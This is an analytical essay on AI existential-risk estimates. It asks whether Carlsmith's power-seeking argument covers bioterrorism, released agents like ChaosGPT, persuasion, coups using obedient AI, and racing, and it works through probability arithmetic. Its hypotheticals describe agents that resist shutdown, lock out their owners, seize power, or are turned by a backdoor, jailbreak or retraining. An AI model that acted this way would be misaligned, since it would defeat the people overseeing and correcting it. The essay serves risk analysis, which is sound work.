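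An AI system that helps a terrorist design a virus doesn't need goals of its own. It doesn't have to plan anything or understand what power is, and it can contribute to a catastrophe while obeying its user perfectly. The attack could therefore happen even if all six premises were false, including premise 1. A tool for designing viruses also doesn't make APS systems cheaper to build or harder to align, so bioterrorism has no counterpart in the power-seeking argument. It is loosely connected to premise 5, because Carlsmith lists biological weapons among the means a power-seeking system might use against people. But that danger comes from what the system can do, and it would exist without terrorists.

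For a long time, most of the evidence on how much AI helps would-be terrorists came from written exercises. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies in which people with a language model did not produce significantly more workable plans for a biological attack than people with only the internet. A plan is also much easier to produce than a pathogen, since laboratory work takes manual skill that people rarely learn from text.

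*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the laboratory work itself. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody told the participants how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

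Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded instead of four, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

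Other measures favoured AI slightly. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into smaller steps and tracked 22 of them. For 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants with the models came to think less of them as the weeks passed, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

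These results don't fit well with the claim that AI assistants could increase the number of people able to make a pathogen by orders of magnitude, since even the top of the range, 2.6, is far below ten. But the trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, and newer models are more capable. It also doesn't show how much a model would help someone with a few years of training, who might be the more dangerous user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expected in 2025 that language models would become useful for such work rather soon, and cited reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that year as evidence that this had begun.

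The 6.6 percent figure is perhaps more troubling, because those five novices succeeded without AI. They had free use of a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to find or build, and completing a training exercise is not the same as making a weapon. Still, AI is only one of several factors changing the barriers, and an estimate of the risk has to separate out how much AI adds.

### Whose intention counts

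A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project got around the model's safety filters and turned it into ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent instructed to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it gathered research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets to try to influence people. It couldn't plan far ahead, hack computers or spread, so it did no serious harm. A much more capable successor could show most of the power-seeking behaviours on Carlsmith's list, but it would be following instructions.

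Premises 3 and 4 depend on what a system's designers intend, but ChaosGPT had two sets of designers. OpenAI trained the underlying model and did not want it to pursue global dominance, while the people who set up the agent asked for that. Carlsmith deliberately leaves the notion of intention vague, and assumes that lying, stealing money, resisting shutdown and harming people are "generally" unintended. That assumption works for ordinary products but not for an agent whose instructions require such behaviour.

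Whether premise 4 covers malicious use may depend on the method. Carlsmith judges a system by its responses to inputs, not by what it does after someone changes its internal workings, which he compares to performing brain surgery on a loyal soldier. If a terrorist uses a cleverly worded prompt to get a model to seek power, the model has behaved in a way its developer did not intend. One could attribute this to the model's objectives, since it adopts the goals of almost anyone who asks in the right way, and premise 4 might then cover the damage. But if the terrorist downloads the model and retrains it to seek power, it behaves as its new designer intended.

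It would be strange for premise 4 to depend on whether someone tricks a model with prompts or retrains it. The same person could release an equally dangerous agent either way, and might choose based only on the access they had. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that anyone who can use a model can try to trick it with prompts, while retraining requires the model itself or a service that lets customers adjust it. They add that a small amount of retraining can cheaply undo a developer's safety training.

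A more consistent reading is that the intentions that matter are those of whoever gave the agent its goal. If that person wanted it to seek power, the power-seeking is intended, even if the company that built the underlying model tried to prevent it. This fits an example in one of Carlsmith's footnotes, where Bob, who wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, builds a machine called Fred with the same goal. Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob as long as it keeps trying to make paperclips. Alignment in this sense is a relation between a system and its maker, however strange or terrible the maker's aims are.

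This reading also fits the argument's underlying concern that AI systems "we've lost control over" might take power. A terrorist who successfully directs an agent hasn't lost control of it. The disadvantage is that premise 4 then leaves out attacks that the model's developer worked hard to prevent. Carlsmith's definitions don't rule out the developer's point of view, and a reader who prefers it would give premise 4 a somewhat higher probability.

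### When a released agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose a criminal releases an agent with orders to steal money from banks and avoid detection. It breaks into several banks and copies itself to other computers so that the police can't remove it. The criminal intended all of this, so it doesn't count towards premise 4. Then the agent calculates that its owner is likely to be arrested and to reveal where the copies are, so it locks him out of his accounts and continues on its own. From that point it is seeking power in a way he did not intend, because of a flaw in the objective he gave it.

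Only the damage the agent did after breaking with its criminal owner could count towards the trillion dollars in premise 4. In practice, nobody would be able to separate that damage from the earlier damage, because the copies the owner wanted would be the same copies that later made the agent impossible to stop.

ChaosGPT's instructions would be much harder to exceed, because "establish global dominance" allows almost any method, and an agent told to attain immortality is following orders when it resists being switched off. If its author changed his mind and tried to stop it, his original instructions might require it to resist him.

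Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung usefully distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A system is statically aligned with a person if its goals match what that person wants now, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching as the person's wishes change. A capable version of ChaosGPT could be statically aligned with its author at release and ignore him if he later changed his mind. If his original intention is what matters, its resistance is still intended, and premise 4 could be false even after the agent had taken power from everyone, including him. The same resistance is unintended if judged by his new wishes.

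This makes the released agent the most awkward case in the catalogue. It could bring about the outcome that premises 5 and 6 describe, with AI systems in permanent control and humanity powerless, yet an estimate based on the six premises would exclude it on a technicality, because one person wanted the agent to seek power. The exclusion of bioterrorism is easier to understand, since it leads to a different kind of catastrophe from the one in the premises.

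People might release agents for several reasons, and for some of those reasons the resulting power-seeking would be unintended. Hendrycks and colleagues mention people who want to cause harm, people who believe that AI should replace humanity, and people who become attached to chatbots and demand that they be freed. They quote the AI scientist Richard Sutton's argument that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. Holding this view is very different from releasing a dangerous agent, but someone else who held it might release one.

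| Why someone releases the agent | Does that person want it to take power? | Could its power-seeking count towards premise 4? |
|---|---|---|
| To cause destruction | Yes, as a means | Only if it goes beyond what the person wanted |
| To let AI replace humanity | Yes, as an end | Probably not |
| To give it freedom or rights | Perhaps not | Yes, if it seeks power anyway |
| As an experiment or a joke | No | Yes |

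The power-seeking argument therefore covers only part of the risk from people releasing agents. Each person willing to release one adds to the number of careless deployers, which makes premise 4 more likely. But those who want the agent to take power can cause a catastrophe even if premise 4 is false.

### Persuasion

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI systems could tailor disinformation to each reader and talk to millions of people at once. Some people would trust such a system more than a newspaper or a politician. In 2023, hundreds of thousands were already paying for chatbots marketed as friends or lovers, and whoever controls such a chatbot could use it to send users political messages that seem to come from a friend.

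An AI system that manipulates politics for its own ends is seeking power. Carlsmith includes this among his examples and cites Russia's intervention in the 2016 American election to illustrate the kind of influence a system might try to gain. If a campaign manager tells the system to send voters manipulative messages, the manager is the one seeking power, and premise 4 doesn't cover the case, even though the messages would look the same to voters.

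AI persuasion can still make a premise more probable when humans order it. People who no longer trust any source of information would find it hard to agree that a warning shot had happened, let alone agree on what to do about it. That would weaken the response to power-seeking systems and make premise 5 more probable. A company could also use persuasive AI to convince legislators that a risky product was safe.

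Persuasion is harder to connect to a catastrophe without unintended power-seeking. Even an AI system that argued better than the best human campaigners would have to reach people, hold their attention against competing messages, and change what they do as well as what they say. If it reached 30 percent of a country's voters and switched one in fifty of them from one candidate to the other, 0.6 percent of all votes would move, and the gap between the candidates would change by 1.2 percentage points. This could decide a close election, unless the other side had a similar system. But millions of people would die, or lose their freedom for good, only if the winner then did something terrible that the loser would not have done.

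War is one way this could happen. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American newspapers in the 1890s pushed for war with Spain because sensational stories sold copies. The newspapers' influence on the war is debatable, but a similar campaign between nuclear powers could be catastrophic even if it only slightly raised the chance of fighting. Persuasion is therefore a split hazard too. Without unintended power-seeking, its worst effects depend on what governments and their leaders do, so anyone adding up the risks should avoid counting the same war or dictatorship under two headings.

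Censorship may be a more dependable way to turn influence into lasting power, because a government doesn't have to win an argument if most people never hear the other side. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a government that offers its citizens an AI fact-checker. It corrects most misconceptions, so people learn to rely on it, but it gives false answers about the government's human rights abuses.

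### Rule by a few people with obedient AI

Dictators have always needed police to watch the population, soldiers to put down revolts, and officials to carry out orders, and any of these people may refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit by letting a very small group monitor and control everyone else. It could also help a regime survive its leader's death, which is when many regimes have fallen. A company that controlled powerful AI might gain similar influence over a government without overthrowing it.

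Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain why success at alignment could make malicious use worse. An aligned AI system is always aligned with somebody, whether its designers, its users or a wider group. If it pursues only that group's aims, it gives no weight to anyone else's interests. Researchers who think a misaligned system could overpower humanity should therefore also expect that a few people controlling an equally capable, obedient system could do the same. An aligned system might be more useful for seizing power than a misaligned one, because a long plan needs agents that reliably follow it.

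The result would look much like the disempowerment in premise 5. If ten people ruled the other eight billion, nearly all of humanity would have lost power. But premise 5 depends on premise 4, and here the AI systems seek power only for the people who control them. Carlsmith also counts nations, companies and other organisations made up of people as human agents, though he adds that this doesn't make them innocent.

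| | Takeover by power-seeking AI | Rule by a few people with obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | AI systems | The rulers |
| Must premise 4 be true? | Yes, in Carlsmith's argument | No |
| Position of most people | Permanently powerless | Powerless, perhaps permanently |
| What might end it | Very little that people could do | A change of heart, a quarrel among the rulers, or a foreign rival |
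| Is it an existential catastrophe? | 95 percent likely, on Carlsmith's figures | Needs a separate estimate |

That separate estimate would probably be below 95 percent. Human rulers need air, food and a habitable planet, and most care about at least a few other people, so they have less reason than a misaligned AI system to let humanity die out. They or their successors might also decide to give power back.

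Whether a future totalitarian regime would be an existential catastrophe depends on what one means by humanity's potential. Carlsmith writes in a footnote that such a regime could create a very good world if it wanted to, but only in the sense that he could jump out of a window. If humanity's potential is the best future that somebody could still choose, the regime might not be an existential catastrophe. If it also depends on how likely that choice is, the regime probably would be. Well-meaning rulers could also do lasting damage. Hendrycks and colleagues ask readers to imagine advanced AI systems trained in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have noticed, and warn that current systems could make the moral mistakes of our own time permanent.

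Some attempts to seize power would again raise the question of whose intention counts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention that someone might plant a hidden backdoor in a system during training and later use it to take control. Suppose one engineer at a large laboratory does this, and the system then helps him seize power. His colleagues also designed the system, but they didn't intend this. If what counts is the intention of the person who gave the system its goal, the power-seeking is intended and the event is a coup. From the company's point of view, it looks more like the failure in premises 3 and 4.

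A coup could also turn into the kind of takeover that Carlsmith describes. A general who uses AI agents to overthrow a government has to give them weapons, access to communications, and orders not to let anyone interfere. If their objectives are faulty, they may later turn those weapons on him. People who want absolute power seem unlikely to wait for careful safety tests. Concentration of power is therefore another split hazard, since it makes premises 4 and 5 more probable and can also ruin the future if the agents remain obedient.

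### Would AI give anyone that much power?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include misuse of aligned AGI in their list of catastrophic risks, but they doubt that the first to build AGI could dominate the world. Progress may be more continuous than people who expect this seem to imagine, with no particular level of capability that gives its owner control over anyone with weaker AI. If we number the levels, a country at level 30 might easily dominate a rival at level 15 but have only a modest advantage over one at level 29.

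A large lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that rival states could steal the leading model, sabotage its data centres or attack them with missiles. They cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who argue from the history of earlier technologies that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. One reason is that armies need large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture. But AI systems might discover better ways of training their successors, and a small lead could then grow quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard the question as open.

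These objections are stronger against world domination than against a dictatorship in one country. A rival state may have its own AI systems and nuclear weapons, but an opposition party or a court ordering a president to leave office has neither. A leader could therefore use AI to take permanent control at home without being far ahead of foreign competitors. That could be a catastrophe for hundreds of millions of people, but it would be less likely to be existential, because other countries would remain free and might eventually help bring down the regime.

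### Remedies that work against each other

Carlsmith's decision to leave these dangers out of his estimate can be defended on practical grounds, because misuse needs different remedies from unintended power-seeking. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest protecting people from an engineered plague by monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, developing ultraviolet light systems, and improving protective equipment. None of these measures would stop an AI agent from deceiving its developers. In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment for much the same reason.

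The defence is reasonable, but it assumes that people can work on each risk without affecting the others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that they often can't. Developers train models on human feedback to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model's answers more useful to everyone, including people with dangerous questions. Training for harmlessness is supposed to make the model refuse those questions, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. The developers of constitutional AI, a method in which a model supplies much of the feedback, acknowledged that the method could also make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

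Corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system's goals, has a similar drawback. A corrigible system wouldn't resist retraining by its developers, which would help prevent power-seeking, but it also wouldn't resist a dictator who had taken over the laboratory. Developers could instead build a system that refuses to serve anyone with bad aims, but if it misjudged someone's aims, its refusal to accept correction would be just what premise 4 describes.

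Access to models creates another conflict, between two kinds of misuse. Limiting powerful AI to a trusted few makes it harder for terrorists to get, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting the most dangerous systems. But they also warn that governments could go too far and create the conditions for a permanent dictatorship. Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely and lets independent researchers study safety, but it also lets anyone retrain the model for any purpose.

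The table combines these arguments. Its entries are likely directions, not measured effects.

| Remedy | Unintended power-seeking | Misuse by small groups | Misuse by rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make systems follow instructions more reliably | Less likely | More likely | More likely |
| Restrict access to powerful models | Less likely, with fewer careless users | Less likely | More likely |
| Publish model weights | Unclear | More likely | Less likely |
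| Slow down the AI race | Less likely | Less likely | Probably less likely |

Developers could in principle avoid this conflict by aligning a system with the interests of everyone it might affect, so that it would refuse to help with a plague or a coup. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this, but in practice somebody with enough access could retrain the system to serve a narrower group. They are more hopeful about research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when people try to trick it, because such research doesn't make the system obey its users more closely.

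They are also fairly optimistic about social measures. External risk assessments, clear liability for harm, and checks on who buys access could reduce both misuse and misalignment, and they see little reason to think that a measure against one would increase the other. They expect social conditions to matter more for misuse than for a sudden AI takeover. Society can do little once a sufficiently powerful system that aims to disempower humanity is loose, whereas a terrorist still needs equipment, money and time, and other people may notice him. The same measures protect much less against a government that wants to misuse AI, since that government would enforce them.

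## How the four sources change a probability estimate

Malicious use, racing and careless laboratories all add to the risk from AI, but they affect a probability estimate in different ways. A hazard that Carlsmith's premises already cover, such as an AI system's desire for power for its own sake, changes one or more of the probabilities he multiplies. A hazard that they don't cover, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, adds another path to catastrophe without changing the product of those probabilities. A hazard that they partly cover does both.

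Let *T* be the probability of a takeover through the six premises, and *M* the probability of an existential catastrophe by some other path. If the two are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the other, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − *T*) × (1 − *M*).

This is 1 minus the chance that humanity escapes both. Adding *T* and *M* gives a slightly higher answer because it double-counts the cases where both would happen.

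### A worked example

Suppose a reader starts from Carlsmith's six figures but expects a fiercer race than he did, and so raises premise 3 from 40 to 55 percent and premise 4 from 65 to 75 percent. The reader also estimates a 3 percent chance that, by 2070, someone will use an obedient AI system to cause a disaster from which humanity never recovers. All three new numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
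|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 | 5.1% |
| Fiercer race | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.55 (illustrative) × 0.75 (illustrative) × 0.40 × 0.95 | 8.2% |
| Attack with obedient AI | 1 − (1 − 0.0815) × (1 − 0.03 (illustrative)) | 10.9% |

The race and the attack each add about 3 percentage points here, but the race would add less to a lower starting estimate because it multiplies the product by about 1.6. Someone who gives APS systems only a 10 percent chance of becoming possible by 2070 would start at 0.8 percent. The race would raise that to 1.3 percent, while the attack would still add nearly 3 points. People who doubt that such systems are coming therefore have good reason to care more about hazards without a counterpart, such as the attack, than about absorbed ones, such as the race.

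Part of the risk from racing falls outside Carlsmith's argument, because racing could also lead to a war between automated weapons that nobody has lost control of in his sense. Adding an illustrative 1 percent for that path would bring the total to 11.8 percent.

The example leaves premise 5 at 40 percent, which may be a mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that preventing the catastrophes people could recover from lowers the average chance of recovery from those that remain, even though the total risk may fall. A race that causes more failures can instead raise that average. If people could correct all the extra failures under premise 4, premise 5 would fall to about 35 percent, and the race would raise the product to 7.1 percent instead of 8.2. Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, so changing the probability of one means reconsidering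 all that follow.

### Counting the race twice

Carlsmith already allowed for some racing between AI companies in his original estimates for premises 3 and 4, so a reader who raises both just because companies compete counts that competition twice. Raising them makes sense only if the reader expects more competition than Carlsmith did, and he doesn't say how much he expected.

Suppose his 40 percent for premise 3 was an average of two possibilities. In one, which he thought 70 percent likely, there is an intense race and the probability is 46 percent. In the other, competition is milder and the probability is 26 percent. A reader who becomes certain of the intense race should then raise premise 3 to 46 percent and no further. (These numbers are invented too.)

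A more obvious double count happens when someone adds "race risk" to a finished estimate. An expert might put the existential risk from the AI race at 5 percent, with 3 points from races that end in a takeover by power-seeking systems and 2 from wars fought with obedient ones. The reader's 8.2 percent already includes the takeovers, so only the remaining 2 percent should be combined with it, which gives 10.0 percent. Using the expert's whole 5 percent would give 12.7. The overlap isn't clear from the label "race risk", so the reader has to ask the expert how the races end.

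### Quoting 5 percent as the risk from AI

The opposite mistake is to quote Carlsmith's 5 percent as the total risk from AI, which gives every other path a probability of zero. If APS systems were certain to remain impossible until 2070, the probability of premise 1 would be zero and so would the product, but a terrorist could still use a less capable system to design a virus. Sienicki and Sienicki object to using a single multiplication for all AI risk because a factor that is essential to one path may be irrelevant to another.

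The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also separates catastrophe from loss of control. According to the report, malicious use, or dependence on a few AI providers, could be catastrophic even while people remain in control. Losing control, in turn, is not necessarily catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

Part of the confusion may arise because 5 percent is also the median answer in a well-known 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their mean answer was 16.2 percent, so some must have given figures much higher than the median.

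That question covers every cause of disaster and has no end date. A researcher who answered 5 percent probably thought a takeover by 2070 less likely than Carlsmith did in 2021, because the 5 percent also covered malicious use, war and everything after 2070.

Published lists of experts' estimates have the same problem. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats some figures that Wikipedia collected and presents them as estimates of the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. They include 50 percent from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But according to a note, Amodei's range includes "intentional misuse", so it covers more than loss of control.

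### A race, a leak and an attacker

The formula for combining paths assumes they are independent, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways they are not. In one example, a company in a race spends less on information security, and one of its AI systems leaks. Someone with malicious intent is then more likely to obtain and use it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model has a 50 percent chance of leaking in a fierce race, but only 20 percent under the milder competition that Carlsmith assumed. If it leaks, there is a 30 percent chance that someone uses it to cause a global catastrophe, and then a 20 percent chance that humanity never recovers. The chance of a leak leading to an unrecoverable catastrophe is therefore 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 3 percent, in the fierce race, as in the worked example, and 1.2 percent under the milder competition.

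The race therefore makes both the takeover and the attack more likely. The last column below assumes a 50% chance that the race is fierce.

| Path to existential catastrophe | Milder competition | Fierce race | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover through the six premises | 5.1% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Attack with a leaked model | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| At least one of them | 6.3% | 10.9% | 8.6% |

Combining the two averages, 6.6 and 2.1 percent, as if the paths were independent gives a total that is about 0.01 percentage points too high. The worst cases for both paths tend to occur in the same futures, so the paths overlap more than the formula assumes. The error could be larger if the paths had other causes in common. In the extreme case, where every such attack occurred in a future that was heading for a takeover anyway, the total in a fierce race would be 8.2 percent instead of 10.9.

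A shared cause can introduce a larger error through the inputs, usually making the combined estimate too low. A biosecurity expert might estimate the risk of an attack while picturing a well-guarded laboratory, and an AI expert might estimate the risk of a takeover while picturing patient developers. Both estimates would be correct for the conditions the experts pictured, but they would combine to 6.3 percent when the true risk in a fierce race was 10.9 percent.

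The probabilities of the six premises can be multiplied even if the premises are not independent, because each probability is conditional on the premises before it. But people have to condition properly, which Carlsmith warns is hard. They may underestimate how much learning that the earlier premises were true would change their minds, and so treat the premises as less closely connected than they are.

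The next illustration shows how much this could matter. Suppose a race is again as likely as not, and it affects three premises:

| | Milder competition | Fierce race | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Premise 4 | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Premise 5 | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Product of all six premises | 2.0% | 10.2% | 6.1% |

The averages for the three premises are the same as Carlsmith's original credences, and multiplying those gives 5.1 percent. The correct answer is 6.1 percent, because if premise 3 is true, a fierce race is probably under way, which makes premises 4 and 5 more likely than their averages. Ignoring a shared cause therefore underestimates the probability of a chain of premises and overestimates the combined probability of separate paths. On these numbers, the error is much larger for the chain.

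The overview's other examples of connected risks mostly affect the chain of six premises. If a company in a race mistakes general improvements for safety work, it speeds up development and leaves less time to learn how to control the resulting systems, which makes premises 3 and 4 more probable. More powerful automated weapons would make a loss of control deadlier, which supports premise 5.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that people who want to reduce existential risk should not work only on its most direct causes. The figures above give this some support. In the fierce race, preventing every attack with a leaked model would reduce the total from 10.9 to 8.2 percent. Calming the race would reduce it to 6.3 percent, because it would lower both risks without eliminating either. The figures don't show which would be easier to achieve.

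### Surveys that separate the sources

It would be very useful for one group of experts to estimate separately the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 from malicious use, accidents and loss of control, with clear rules for mixed cases. Two surveys from 2026 come fairly close in some respects, but neither gives numbers that can be used directly in the calculation.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks. Several of these, including weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, and the concentration of power, resemble headings in the 2023 overview. According to the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if governments and organisations carried on as they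 were. Even with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they put all 24 above 5 percent.

These figures are much higher than Carlsmith's largely because the threshold for a catastrophe is much lower. It could be more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of damage (a tenth of the amount in premise 4), or serious harm to privacy or democratic norms across a whole civilisation. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20 percent chance, over five years, of AI either acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing harm on a scale that might kill millions. An expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could also meet the study's definition, so the 20 percent is not the chance that millions will die, although a reader could easily take it that way.

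The 24 risks also overlap. MIT Sloan describes competitive dynamics as a condition that can intensify other risks rather than a single harmful use of AI, so a cyberattack made possible by a hurried release might count under both competition and cyberattacks. The study doesn't support the roughly 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸) that would follow if 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing one.

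The other survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives a clearer threshold but separates the sources less. Experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. This event is broader than the outcome of the six premises in that it includes an AI-related plague that kills a billion people even if humanity recovers, but narrower in that it excludes a takeover that leaves everyone alive.

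The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation of AI and transport accidents ranked lower. This ranking is rough and does not give each cause a separate probability. A faulty power grid can easily kill 50 people, but it is harder to see how it would end civilisation, so the most likely source of a small disaster need not be the most likely source of an existential one.

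The line between AI risk and other risks also depends on the forecaster. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Forecasters who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If a nuclear war that began with bad advice from an AI system counts as AI risk, anyone who adds a separate estimate of nuclear risk has to exclude that war from it to avoid counting it twice.

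An earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute is more relevant to malicious use. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain capabilities. Only the increase of 1.2 percentage points counts as AI risk, since the rest would exist anyway. Assuming, purely for illustration, that one in a hundred such epidemics would be existential, the increase would add about 0.5 percentage points over forty years. The 3 percent in the worked example may therefore be too high for bioterrorism alone. "Human-caused" could also include laboratory accidents, which fall under a different source.

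A figure for "loss of control" would also cover more than the six premises do. Hadshar notes that the British government's 2023 AI safety summit divided AI risks into misuse and loss of control, and she treats misaligned power-seeking as one class of loss of control. An automated war that nobody could stop would presumably be another. A survey estimate of 10 percent for loss of control would therefore be consistent with a product of 5 percent for the six premises, and adding the two figures would count takeovers twice.

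### Should anyone combine numbers this uncertain?

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that estimates of an AI catastrophe have little empirical evidence behind them. He adds that policymakers aren't restricted to asking for probabilities, and he promotes other ways to handle uncertainty. Multiplying six guesses and combining the result with a seventh can give a false impression of precision, since the arithmetic doesn't justify the decimal in "10.9 percent".

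Experts' estimates differ by far more than any of the corrections above, so no way of combining paths will settle their disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on their forecasts. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, more than 150 times lower.

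A chain of premises can also give false support to a conclusion someone already held. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a table of scenarios in which the probabilities for each stage were chosen to be consistent with totals that well-known experts had already given. The paper discloses this, and it is a reasonable way to illustrate the experts' views, but splitting the totals into stages doesn't make them more credible. Readers do much the same thing, without saying so, when they adjust the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises until the product feels right.

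Carlsmith shared some of these worries. He suspected that visions of the future this specific are usually wrong, often in ways their authors never considered. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it. His estimate varied less when he sampled the premises' probabilities from ranges than when he set them all high or all low, but he cautioned that sampling missed some of the correlations between the premises.

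Carlsmith thought rough numbers were better than phrases like "significant risk" because they help people find where they disagree. Using fewer premises wouldn't remove the problem, since it can be hard to see in a short argument how many things have to go wrong. And biases in one method don't show that another is better. Someone who refuses to combine the paths may still quote 5 percent for all of AI, and so make a strong assumption about malicious use without noticing.

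The arithmetic may be most useful for showing which corrections matter to which readers. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave products of about 1 and 40 percent. Adding the illustrative 3 percent for an attack using obedient AI would raise the low estimate to 4 percent and the high one only to 42 percent. Leaving out malicious use would therefore hide most of the risk for a reader near the low end, while a reader near the high end would learn much more from re-examining premises 3 to 5.
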